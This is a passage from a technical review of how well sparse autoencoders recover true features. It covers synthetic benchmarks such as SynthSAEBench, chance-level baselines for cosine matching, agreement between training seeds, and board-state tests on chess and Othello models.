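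In a version of the data where all features fire equally often, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, even though the two methods differ only in whether they limit active latents per input or across the whole batch.

In the other version, a few features fire often and most fire rarely, as words do in a language. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three each recovered between 7% and 9%. Explained variance therefore did not reflect the large difference in recovery.

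The SAEs recovered mostly the frequent features, as expected with a reconstruction loss. Missing a feature that fires on one input in a hundred adds a hundred times as much squared error as missing an equally strong feature that fires on one in ten thousand, so training strongly favors the more common feature.

In the abstract of the paper's first version, Korznikov and colleagues wrote that SAEs in general recover only 9% of true features. Their ICML 2026 abstract limits the claim to three of the four SAE types. The correction matters because TopK's results change what the experiment shows.

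Hedging and absorption are unlikely to explain these failures, because the features are independent and each could have its own latent. More likely, training settles on a poor dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues point out that dictionary learning is computationally hard in the worst case, so training isn't guaranteed to find a good one.

### What a random dictionary would score

A calculation that is not in the paper suggests that the BatchTopK SAE's explained variance of 67% is not evidence that it learned anything about the features. Suppose that the latents have random directions unrelated to the features, and that the encoder picks the $k$ latents whose directions have the highest cosine similarities $c_j$ with the input $x$. Each chosen latent fires at strength $\alpha c_j \lVert x\rVert$, where $\alpha$ is a constant.

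Let $S$ be the sum of the $c_j^2$ and $m$ their average. The reconstruction then has length $\alpha S\lVert x\rVert$ along $x$. The rest of each latent's direction points somewhere unrelated, which adds an error with a squared length of about $\alpha^2 S(1-m)\lVert x\rVert^2$. As a share of $\lVert x\rVert^2$, the total error is

$$(1-\alpha S)^2 + \alpha^2 S(1-m),$$

and with the best choice of $\alpha$, the explained share is

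$$\frac{S}{S + 1 - m}.$$

Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the 20 closest to any given vector have an average squared cosine of about 0.078. So $S$ is about 1.56, and the random dictionary explains about 63%. The trained BatchTopK SAE explained only about four percentage points more. With so many latents in so few dimensions, some latents lie fairly close to any input.

### Is the task too hard?

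A natural objection is that no method could recover 3,200 features from 100 dimensions. The theory of compressed sensing deals with a related problem, which is to work out which $k$ of $N$ features are active from $d$ measurements when the feature directions are already known. Practical methods need $d$ to be at least of the order of

$$k \ln\frac{N}{k} = 20 \ln\frac{3200}{20} \approx 101,$$

usually multiplied by a constant above 1. The data has 100 dimensions, so it sits at or beyond the usual limit. In principle, 100 numbers are enough, because with random directions no two different sets of 20 features produce the same activation vector. But finding the right set may require a search through an impossibly large number of combinations.

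TopK found nearly every direction when all features fired equally often. This largely answers the objection for that case, because it shows that the data contains enough information and that ordinary SAE training can extract it. The result is consistent with compressed sensing, since an SAE can learn a direction by averaging over many inputs even if it often misjudges which features are active on a given input.

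A TopK SAE with perfect directions could still fire at the wrong times. Suppose that every active feature has strength 1 and that the encoder measures each feature along its own direction. Interference from the other active features makes these measurements vary with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$, around 0 for inactive features and around 1 for active ones. With 3,180 inactive features, roughly 13 of the 20 highest measurements would belong to inactive features. A trained encoder might do better, but a recovery rate of 99.9% by direction doesn't measure whether the latents fire correctly.

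The objection is stronger when firing rates are uneven. None of the four SAEs recovered even half of the features in that version of the experiment, so it doesn't show that full recovery was possible. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues derive conditions under which an SAE recovers the true features, and conclude that standard SAEs generally fail to recover them unless they are extremely sparse.

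### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to resemble a language model's activations more closely. Its data has 16,384 interdependent features in 768 dimensions. The benchmark draws the feature directions at random, then adjusts them slightly to reduce their overlap. After this adjustment, the absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15.

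The next step decides which features fire. Each feature $i$ has a firing probability $p_i$, which ranges from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest. For every input, the generator draws a normally distributed number $g_i$ for each feature, and the feature fires if

$$g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold is about 0.25 for the most common feature and 3.3 for the rarest. To make features fire together more or less often than chance, the generator builds the $g_i$ partly from 25 random factors that all features share. The resulting correlations between pairs of $g_i$ are weak, typically about 0.05 in either direction. A feature that fires then receives a random strength, with a mean between 4 and 5.

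Two-thirds of the features also belong to a hierarchy, which consists of 128 trees. Each tree has one feature at the root and three levels below it, and every feature above the lowest level has four children. This gives $128 \times (1+4+16+64) = 10{,}880$ features. Three rules apply within a tree:

- A child can fire only if its parent fires.
- At most one child of the same parent can fire on an input. If several would fire, the generator keeps one at random. This imitates categories such as "dog" and "bird", which can't both describe the same animal.
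- A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.

These rules would make the children fire much less often than intended, so the generator raises their probabilities beforehand. Suppose a child should fire on 5% of inputs and its parent fires on 20%. The child must then fire on a quarter of the inputs where its parent fires, so the generator draws it with a probability of 0.25, plus a correction for the times when a sibling replaces it.

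Finally, the generator multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength, sums the results and adds a small constant vector. Inputs have 34 active features on average. The resulting vectors have about the same length as the activations in one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect SAEs for language models to be narrower than the true dictionary. The small size also makes hedging likely, even in an SAE that minimises its loss perfectly. They accept this because they want researchers to find SAEs that recover features cleanly despite being too narrow.

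### The best reconstruction comes with poor recovery

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each value. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and latent F1 but poor explained variance, and the reverse was true of Matching Pursuit SAEs. BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell in between and performed similarly to each other. Selecting by reconstruction would therefore favor Matching Pursuit over Matryoshka, even though Matryoshka recovered the features best.

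The Matryoshka SAEs' advantage shrank at the lowest L0 values, where many of their latents almost never fired. Adding a loss term that trains the inactive latents of each nested level separately reduced this problem but did not remove it. The paper attributes the smaller advantage to these inactive latents rather than to the nested design.

Raising L0 made latents detect more of their features' occurrences, but also fire more often when those features were absent. No L0 value gave both high precision and high recall. The best F1 was about 0.88, from a Matryoshka SAE. If precision and recall were equal, a latent with this score would miss about one in eight of its feature's occurrences, and about one in eight of its firings would be wrong.

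To find out how much of this error was avoidable, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe on labelled activations for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes had a mean F1 of 0.974. Each probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, which is essentially what a latent in a standard SAE encoder does. The encoder could therefore in principle detect the features this well, so the shortfall must come mainly from training without labels. However, the probes had an extra advantage, because the researchers tuned each threshold to maximize F1.

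They also tested whether the results depended on their data settings. Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance for every SAE type except Matryoshka, where inactive latents seem to have interfered, and slightly lowered F1. Reconstruction thus improved as recovery worsened, as one would expect if the SAEs mixed correlated features. A deeper hierarchy and lower firing probabilities left the main ranking unchanged. The clearest exception was that L1 SAEs had the best MCC when feature strengths varied widely, which the researchers could not explain.

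### How Matching Pursuit exploits superposition

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the amount of superposition by using between 256 and 1,536 dimensions for the same features. Fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for every type of SAE except Matching Pursuit, whose explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell.

The likely cause is its encoder. A standard SAE chooses all its active latents at once from the original input. If two of them overlap, both may respond to the same part of the input, and the reconstruction then counts that part twice. Matching Pursuit avoids this by choosing its latents one at a time. If $r_t$ is what remains of the input after $t$ steps and the next latent has direction $d$, then

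$$\lVert r_{t+1}\rVert^2 = \lVert r_t\rVert^2 - \langle d, r_t\rangle^2 .$$

The error can therefore never rise, even if the chosen latent corresponds to no feature on that input. Such choices reduce the error more when the same number of latents share fewer dimensions. With 4,096 random latents in 256 dimensions, the best match to a given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.22, so the first step removes about 5% of the squared length. In 1,536 dimensions, the best match is about 0.09, and the first step removes less than 1%.

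Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit overfits superposition noise, meaning accidental overlaps between features. They suggest that this may explain why researchers have found the simple encoder of a standard SAE hard to beat. The experiment shows the pattern clearly because it changes only the number of dimensions and, to allow for the change in SAE size, the amount of training. It does not prove that the encoder is the cause, since Matching Pursuit SAEs also learn different dictionaries. Still, the result is a reason for caution about new designs, because a more powerful encoder can improve the usual plot of error against L0 without recovering the features any better.

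### Why the two tests differ in severity

Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs mostly recovered less than a tenth of the features, while the best SynthSAEBench latents detected their features fairly well. Much of this gap comes from differences in the two datasets' settings. Several entries in this table are calculated from those settings and do not appear in either paper.

| | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
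|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 32 | 21 |
| Active features per dimension | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| $k\ln(N/k)$ divided by dimensions | 1.01 | 0.27 |
| Typical cosine with closest feature | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Latents per feature | 1 | 0.25 |
| Dependence between features | None | Hierarchy, exclusion and correlation |
| Explained variance of a random dictionary | 0.63 | 0.21 (at an L0 of 25) |

SynthSAEBench has more complicated dependencies than the crowded dataset, but its features are much easier to tell apart. The last row matters most for interpreting explained variance. In the crowded dataset, an SAE gets most of its explained variance without learning any features. On SynthSAEBench, a random dictionary would explain only about a fifth of the variance, so a high score requires the SAE to learn something about the data, though not necessarily the individual features.

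The scores also differ because the two groups measured recovery differently. Korznikov and colleagues report the share of all features that the SAE recovered. On SynthSAEBench, that share could hardly exceed 25% because the SAE has a quarter as many latents as features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead average F1 over the latents, so features without a latent don't directly lower the score.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting would only make recovery harder, because their features are independent and real ones are not. But their features are also unrealistically crowded. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and even among ten trillion random directions, each would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.16 with its closest neighbour. Real features needn't point in random directions, and related concepts may lie much closer together. Still, a recovery rate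 of 7% to 9% in 100 dimensions does not estimate what SAEs recover from a language model.

A similar caution applies to SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it a lower-bound test. They argue that an SAE has little hope on a real model if it fails on data built to fit the superposition hypothesis. This holds only if the data is no harder than a real model's activations in other respects. They set the overlap to match their estimate for a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but their formula gives less overlap for models with 6,000 or more dimensions, even with ten trillion features. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings and that real networks may have properties they did not think to include. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* avoids part of this difficulty by using the data to test metrics instead of SAEs.

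 The paper, from May 2026, assumes that an SAE of the recommended width learns roughly the 4,096 most common features.

### The same data with a different winner

Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench data, which removes the difference between the datasets. They measured recovery by mean max cosine similarity.

| SAE type | Explained variance at L0 20 | Recovery at L0 20 | Explained variance at L0 100 | Recovery at L0 100 |
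|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK came first again. Matryoshka came last, which contradicts the results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who ranked it first but did not test TopK. The two groups used different training settings, L0 values and recovery measures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned their Matryoshka SAEs to keep latents active, whereas Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own synthetic experiment. Either group's ranking may therefore depend on how well it trained each type of SAE.

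Explained variance and recovery ranked the eight SAEs in almost the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Explained variance was therefore useful for comparing the SAEs, but it was a poor measure of how well each one recovered the true features. For example, BatchTopK at an L0 of 100 and TopK at an L0 of 20 both explained about 89% to 90% of the variance, but their recovery scores were 0.49 and 0.64.

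TopK's success has limits too. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. They gave all the features a shared component $v$, so that each direction is proportional to

$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_j + \sqrt{\rho}\,v,$$

where $u_j$ is the feature's own random direction and $\rho$ is roughly the cosine similarity between any two features. At $\rho = 0$, TopK worked reasonably well. At $\rho = 0.9$ and an L0 of 16, 97.7% of its latents never fired, so most features could not have had a working latent of their own. The experiment is extreme, and Chaudhry and colleagues left out the extra loss that researchers normally use to revive inactive TopK latents. Korznikov and colleagues themselves think that TopK's advantage comes from their simplified data, because on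 Gemma-2-2B, versions with randomly frozen parts remained competitive with a fully trained TopK SAE.

### Near-zero error with almost no matches

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports the largest gap between reconstruction and recovery. The experiment follows a plan from a published research agenda on when SAEs recover a known dictionary and when they merge features that depend on each other. The data has 256 features in 64 dimensions, and about 8 fire on each input when all are independent. In some versions, some features form parent-child pairs.

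Plascencia trained 200 L1 SAEs across ten combinations of sparsity penalty, SAE width and share of parent-child pairs. Their squared error was at most about a thousandth of the activations' average squared length. But even in the best combination, on average only 3.6% of the features had their own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 raised the best average to about 13%. No SAE recovered the full dictionary, and none merged a pair of features by the study's definition, even when every feature belonged to a parent-child pair.

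Longer training did not help. When Plascencia doubled the number of updates for the 20 SAEs at one of the more promising settings, the median best cosine rose only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia also trained 3,300 more SAEs on small random batches, as is usual in practice, covering all 165 combinations in the plan. Again, none recovered the dictionary, and the highest average share of matched features was 4.6%. A third of these SAEs had only 128 latents, so they could not have recovered all 256 features.

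The near-perfect reconstruction is less surprising than it sounds because the SAEs were not sparse. Their density of active units was 10 to 28 times the true density. This works out to at least 75 active latents on an average input at all ten settings, more than the 64 dimensions of the data. The count includes extremely weak activations, but anyone who checked L0 would still have seen a sign of trouble. Checking L0 would not have revealed a problem in Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs, because their L0 was correct.

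The study therefore shows more about L1 training than about reconstruction at a fixed L0. It also doesn't explain why Conjecture's early L1 SAEs succeeded on artificial data. Plascencia suggests that this study's denser data, plain training method and strict matching threshold may all contribute to the difference. Conjecture's data had twice as many features as dimensions, while this data has four times as many. The penalties may also have been too weak, since the strongest was only 0.01 and feature strengths were between 1 and 2. The experiment did not test a stronger penalty, which might not have helped, because matches got worse between 0.003 and 0.01.

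## When measures of recovery disagree with one another

Of the two groups in the last section, one ranked Matryoshka SAEs first and the other ranked them last on similar data, perhaps partly because they measured recovery differently. "Recovery" can refer to at least three properties of a latent: its decoder direction matches a feature, it fires on the inputs that contain the feature, or changing it changes what the network does with the feature. A latent can have one of these properties and lack another.

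### The right direction at the wrong times

For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data, covering five SAE types at seven values of L0 from 15 to 45. MCC stayed above 0.55 throughout and either rose gently with L0 or levelled off. Latent F1 fell steadily as L0 rose in four of the five types, and in the fifth, Matryoshka, it peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. Choosing L0 by MCC would therefore often give a different value from choosing it by F1.

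At a higher L0, latents fire more often on inputs that don't contain their features, which can lower F1 but doesn't affect MCC. Suppose 50 of 1,000 inputs contain a feature, and a latent has exactly that feature's direction.

| | Low L0 | High L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Firings with the feature present | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Firings with the feature absent | 10 of 950 | 150 of 950 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.25 |
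| Recall | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Cosine similarity with the feature | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The latent contributes the maximum 1.00 to the MCC in both cases, although three-quarters of its firings at high L0 are wrong. F1 has a different limitation, because it counts weak and strong activations equally. It is 0.40 whether the 150 false firings are all weaker than the 50 true ones or just as strong. If they are all weaker, a higher threshold removes them and the latent is still a good detector, but if they are just as strong, no threshold helps.

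In a more extreme case, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE among its latents. This leaves the MCC unchanged, because the set of directions is the same, but almost every latent then writes the wrong direction when it fires. Sparse probing accuracy barely changed (from 0.858 to 0.857) and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, since both depend only on the encoder. A score for editing one attribute of an entity without disturbing others fell from 0.697 to 0.290, the level of an SAE with random weights.

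Even a perfect dictionary with perfect reconstruction does not determine which latents fire. Take four feature directions in three dimensions:

$$f_1, f_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, \pm 1, 0), \qquad f_3, f_4 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, 0, \pm 1).$$

Since $f_1 + f_2 = f_3 + f_4$, an input with features 1 and 2 is the same vector as an input with features 3 and 4. If an SAE with the true dictionary encodes the first input with latents 3 and 4, it has the right L0 and no reconstruction error, but both active latents are wrong. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves more generally that two different encoders can share the same dictionary, sparsity limit and error bound. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* also concludes that exact reconstruction with the correct dictionary doesn't guarantee the correct activations. Sums of random directions almost never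 match exactly, but a near match is enough for the same mistake if the SAE tolerates some error.

### Matched latents that never fire

To find out whether a latent affects the network, a researcher has to change it and observe the result. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) did this for latents that looked correct by cosine similarity. The study is a single-author preprint, and its main results come from a small artificial network.

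The network compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and reconstructs them. Each feature is absent from 95% of inputs. In training, the network dropped the ten least important features and kept 22. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional activations and audited two of them. The better one had 4 active latents per input. The other, a deliberately degraded example, had 13, which is far too many for inputs with fewer than two active features on average.

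For each of the 22 features, Bal took the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity and counted the feature as recovered if the value was at least 0.90. Three tests followed:

- Bal presented 500 inputs containing only that feature and recorded how often the latent fired.
- On the same kind of input, Bal set the latent to zero and divided the drop in that feature's output by the average change in the other outputs.
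- On inputs without the feature, Bal forced the latent on and measured whether the feature's output rose.

In the first run, 17 of the 22 matched latents in the degraded SAE never fired for their features, compared with 2 of 22 in the better SAE. Bal calls these latents causally inert, because they were already at zero and setting them to zero had no effect.

The 77% in Bal's abstract comes from the 17 of 22 pairs that were inert, and the abstract applies it to features that passed the 0.90 threshold. But the 22 pairs include every feature's best match, however poor, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 inert pairs as having passed, so the 77% is not a rate of false matches. Bal later retrained both SAEs with fully deterministic computation. Among the features that passed in this second run, 3 of 18 (17%) were inert in the degraded SAE and 2 of 22 (9%) in the better one. The better SAE's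 rate was also 9% in the first run.

The five inert matches in the second run all had high cosine similarities, from 0.986 to 0.9998, and the same cause. The network had stored some features in pairs with opposite directions, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did, and the SAE learned one latent for each pair. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, so this latent matched both features almost perfectly. But a latent can't take negative values, so it fired for only one of them. Latent 78 of the better SAE, for example, fired on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8, which points the opposite way.

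A matching rule that kept the sign would have rejected all five pairs without any intervention, so much of the result is a criticism of unsigned cosine similarity, which MCC also uses. But ignoring the sign doesn't explain every case. The inert match that passed in the first run had a cosine of only 0.92. Bal attributes failures of this kind to competition, where other latents keep taking the $k$ available places. In the second run, one such latent was so close to the limit that it counted as inert on Windows but not on Linux.

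The opposite pairs also show that a latent can affect a feature's output without ever firing for that feature. Latent 78 never fires for feature 8, so anyone monitoring it will miss the feature. But when Bal pushed the latent in the negative direction, feature 8's output rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

Bal tested features one at a time and trained only one SAE of each kind in the second run, so the percentages are rough. In a smaller check on GPT-2 small, an early open language model, Bal estimated directions for 83 hand-written concepts from example prompts and lowered the cosine threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, but the latent for one of them never fired. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which may be due to errors in the estimated directions.

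### What a random dictionary would score

A cosine similarity also needs a comparison with chance. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in $d$ dimensions is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. The probability that it exceeds $c$ falls off approximately as $e^{-dc^2/2}$. Among $N$ random directions, the closest one therefore lies near the value at which $N e^{-dc^2/2} = 1$, which gives

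$$c_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}} .$$

The formula gives about 0.40 for 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, as in Korznikov and colleagues' data, and about 0.16 for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, as in SynthSAEBench. These values are slightly high, and more careful estimates are 0.36 and 0.14. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives chance levels from the same kind of argument and reports predictions within 0.03% of the measured values in 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

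The number of dimensions matters much more than the number of directions, which enters only through its logarithm. One of the Matryoshka SAEs in the last section had a recovery score of 0.31 on SynthSAEBench data, about twice the chance level. The same score in the 100-dimensional dataset would be below chance. One way to compare scores is to rescale them so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1:

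$$\frac{c - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}} .$$

After the correction, a raw score of 0.50 becomes 0.22 in the 100-dimensional dataset and 0.42 on SynthSAEBench. The SAEs in Plascencia's results had a median best cosine between 0.5 and 0.7, which overstates recovery because 256 random directions in 64 dimensions would already give about 0.35.

In very few dimensions, the formula breaks down and chance levels become very high. Bal's SAEs have 128 latents in 8 dimensions, and the formula gives them an impossible value above 1. By exact calculation, the closest of 128 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.83 with a given feature, and about 11% of features would pass the 0.90 threshold by luck. In Bal's first set of experiments, SAEs with 13 active latents recovered 11% of the features by this test, on average over three seeds. Cosine matching therefore provided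 no evidence that those SAEs had recovered anything, which makes it unsurprising that most of the matched latents never fired. In the second run, 18 of 22 features passed, which is far above chance, but the size of the change shows how much the degraded SAE varies from run to run.

### Agreement between training runs

Without a ground-truth dictionary, researchers can train the same SAE twice with different random seeds and compare the latents. If both runs find the features the model uses, their latents should match.

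Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the latents in an SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, also appeared in a run with another seed. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a strict matching rule based on their work. The rule pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines exceed 0.7. Chance matches are not a concern, because the closest random direction in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B would have a cosine of about 0.08.

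Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They propose that researchers routinely report the MCC between two trained dictionaries, which they call PW-MCC, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, they obtained a PW-MCC of about 0.80, one of the two highest values among seven SAE types.

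The 30% and the 0.80 are not directly comparable, because the 30% is the share of latents that pass a strict test on both encoder and decoder, while the 0.80 is an average cosine over decoder directions alone. The models and SAE sizes also differ, and Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. The two groups do seem to disagree about which SAEs are most stable, since Paulo and Belrose saw greater stability with the L1 penalty.

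Latents also vary widely around the average of 0.80. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the most frequently active latents had an average cosine of 0.96 with their partners in the other run, while the rarest averaged 0.51. They then asked a language model to rate the similarity of written explanations of paired latents from 1 to 10. Latents with more similar directions tended to have more similar explanations. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the pairs with the lowest cosines averaged 1.7.

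Song and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions to argue that agreement between seeds can stand in for recovery. Agreement rose and fell with the true MCC during training and ended near the same value. The final MCC was 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for L1 SAEs. The chance level is high here too, a little below 0.6 for 16 random directions by a rough estimate, so the L1 SAEs had recovered almost nothing. In this experiment, where the SAEs had the right number of latents, agreement was high when recovery was nearly complete and low when it was nearly absent.

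### Reconstruction settles before the dictionary does

Several studies from 2026 measured how agreement between dictionaries from different seeds develops during training, and all found that it lags behind reconstruction. Liu trained TopK SAEs on a small transformer that performs arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, when the dictionaries still agreed no better than random ones. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the chance level. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same pattern, and also that agreement about when latents fire lags behind agreement about their directions.

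Ratios to chance, like Liu's, are hard to compare between models with different numbers of dimensions, because the chance level limits how high the ratio can be. A chance level of 0.30 limits it to about 3.3, while 0.13 allows almost 8. Liu's ratios of 4.3 to 4.7 for Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, therefore do not show that its dictionaries are more reproducible than those of the arithmetic model.

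The amount of training data has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to the reference. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that passed the strict test was much lower:

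| Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Both cosines also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The middle column is less reassuring than it looks because a shared partner can mean very little. In one weakly aligned pair from another SAE, the small-sample latent fired on the word "average" and its partner on mathematical formatting. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both latents have the same index. This suggests the SAEs started from the same random weights, which could make partners agree even before much training.

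These results make reconstruction weaker evidence of feature recovery. If two latents each have a cosine of at least $c$ with the same feature, the angle between them is at most twice $\arccos c$, so their cosine with each other is at least $2c^2 - 1$. For $c = 0.95$, this is 0.80. Two dictionaries that agree only at chance level therefore can't both have closely recovered the same features, even if both reconstruct well.

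### Why agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient

The bound applies only when both runs have a latent for the same feature, and correct runs can differ in which features they cover or how often they repeat them. Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 features. The MCC with the true features was 0.95, but the agreement between seeds was only 0.77. They attribute this gap to the spare latents, since several latents can match one feature about equally well and different runs settle on different sets. The averages also differ because the MCC with the true features includes only the best 80 latents, while the agreement between runs includes all 160. Two runs of a narrow SAE could also overlap little, even if both learn real features, when the model has far more features than the SAE has latents.

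Measures of recovery can also disagree when a feature occupies a space of several dimensions rather than a single direction. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with such features. SAEs recovered the space reliably but divided it into latents differently with each seed. In a plane, for instance, one run might learn two perpendicular directions and another the same two rotated by 45 degrees. No cosine between directions from different runs then exceeds 0.71, although both pairs span the same plane. In language models, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable latent matters little by itself.

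If the sparsity limit is loose enough, two SAEs can disagree completely even when the data contain only one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie along a direction $v$. One SAE can have the two latents $\cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u$, where $u$ is perpendicular to $v$. When both fire equally, the $u$ parts cancel and the reconstruction is exact. A second SAE can do the same with another perpendicular direction $u'$. At $\theta = 80°$, every latent in one SAE has an absolute cosine of only 0.03 with every latent in the other, and no latent resembles $v$. In this case the disagreement reflects a real failure to recover $v$, which can't be detected from reconstruction error because both SAEs reconstruct perfectly.

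Agreement between runs, however, can come from a shared mistake. If the training loss favours a wrong dictionary, every successful run will move towards it. In the hedging example, a latent that mixes two perpendicular features in a ratio of 6 to 4 has a cosine of 0.83 with the main feature, but if all seeds learn that mixture, they agree perfectly. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* concludes that the loss itself can cause features to merge and split, so averaging over more seeds or data would not fix this. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same dictionary, but only if training reaches the optimum and all optima contain the same latents. Those conditions do not require the shared dictionary to be the true one.

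The training procedure can raise agreement between seeds before the SAEs have learned much. When Liu reset latents that had stopped firing, a common way to revive them, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of SAEs trained without resets.

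## Tests on models whose structure is partly known

Researchers know every feature in artificial activations, but no network uses those features. Artificial activations also contain no text, so *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* could not test automated interpretability scores on them. Trained networks avoid both problems, and researchers partly know the structure of some of them. They may know which facts about the input the network has to track, or they may have traced the computation it performs or even built it in. They usually still have to assume that the network represents those facts in the way they labelled them. If it doesn't, a test can penalize an SAE for finding a real feature.

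### Board positions as reference features

A chess transcript lists the moves but not the board positions, so a model that predicts legal moves has to infer where the pieces are. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used this to build a list of reference features. They trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games.

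The reference features are yes-or-no properties of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these properties (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece), and Othello has 128. A separate list for chess covers strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned.

The first score, coverage, asks whether the SAE has a single latent that detects each property. A latent counts as on when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. For a list $G$ of properties,

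$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_{t,\,j}\; F1\big(z_j > t\, z_j^{\max};\; g\big).$$

The second score, board reconstruction, measures how well the latents together predict the board. In a first set of 1,000 games, the researchers find which properties hold at least 95% of the time when a given latent fires. In 1,000 new games, they predict a property whenever any latent linked to it fires. The score is the F1 of the predicted board against the real one, averaged over positions.

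| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Best SAE, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores for models with random weights show that the SAEs depended on what the networks had learned. The linear probes show that the activations contain almost the whole board, so the SAEs missed or scattered some of the information. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it in that form.

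Coverage is much lower than reconstruction, probably because several latents often share one property. Suppose four latents each fire on a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and nowhere else. Each has perfect precision, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. Together they detect the knight every time, so reconstruction is perfect, but coverage for this property is only 0.4. The labels don't show whether the model has one feature for a knight on f3 or several for the situations in which it occurs, so we can't tell from them whether the SAE has made a mistake.

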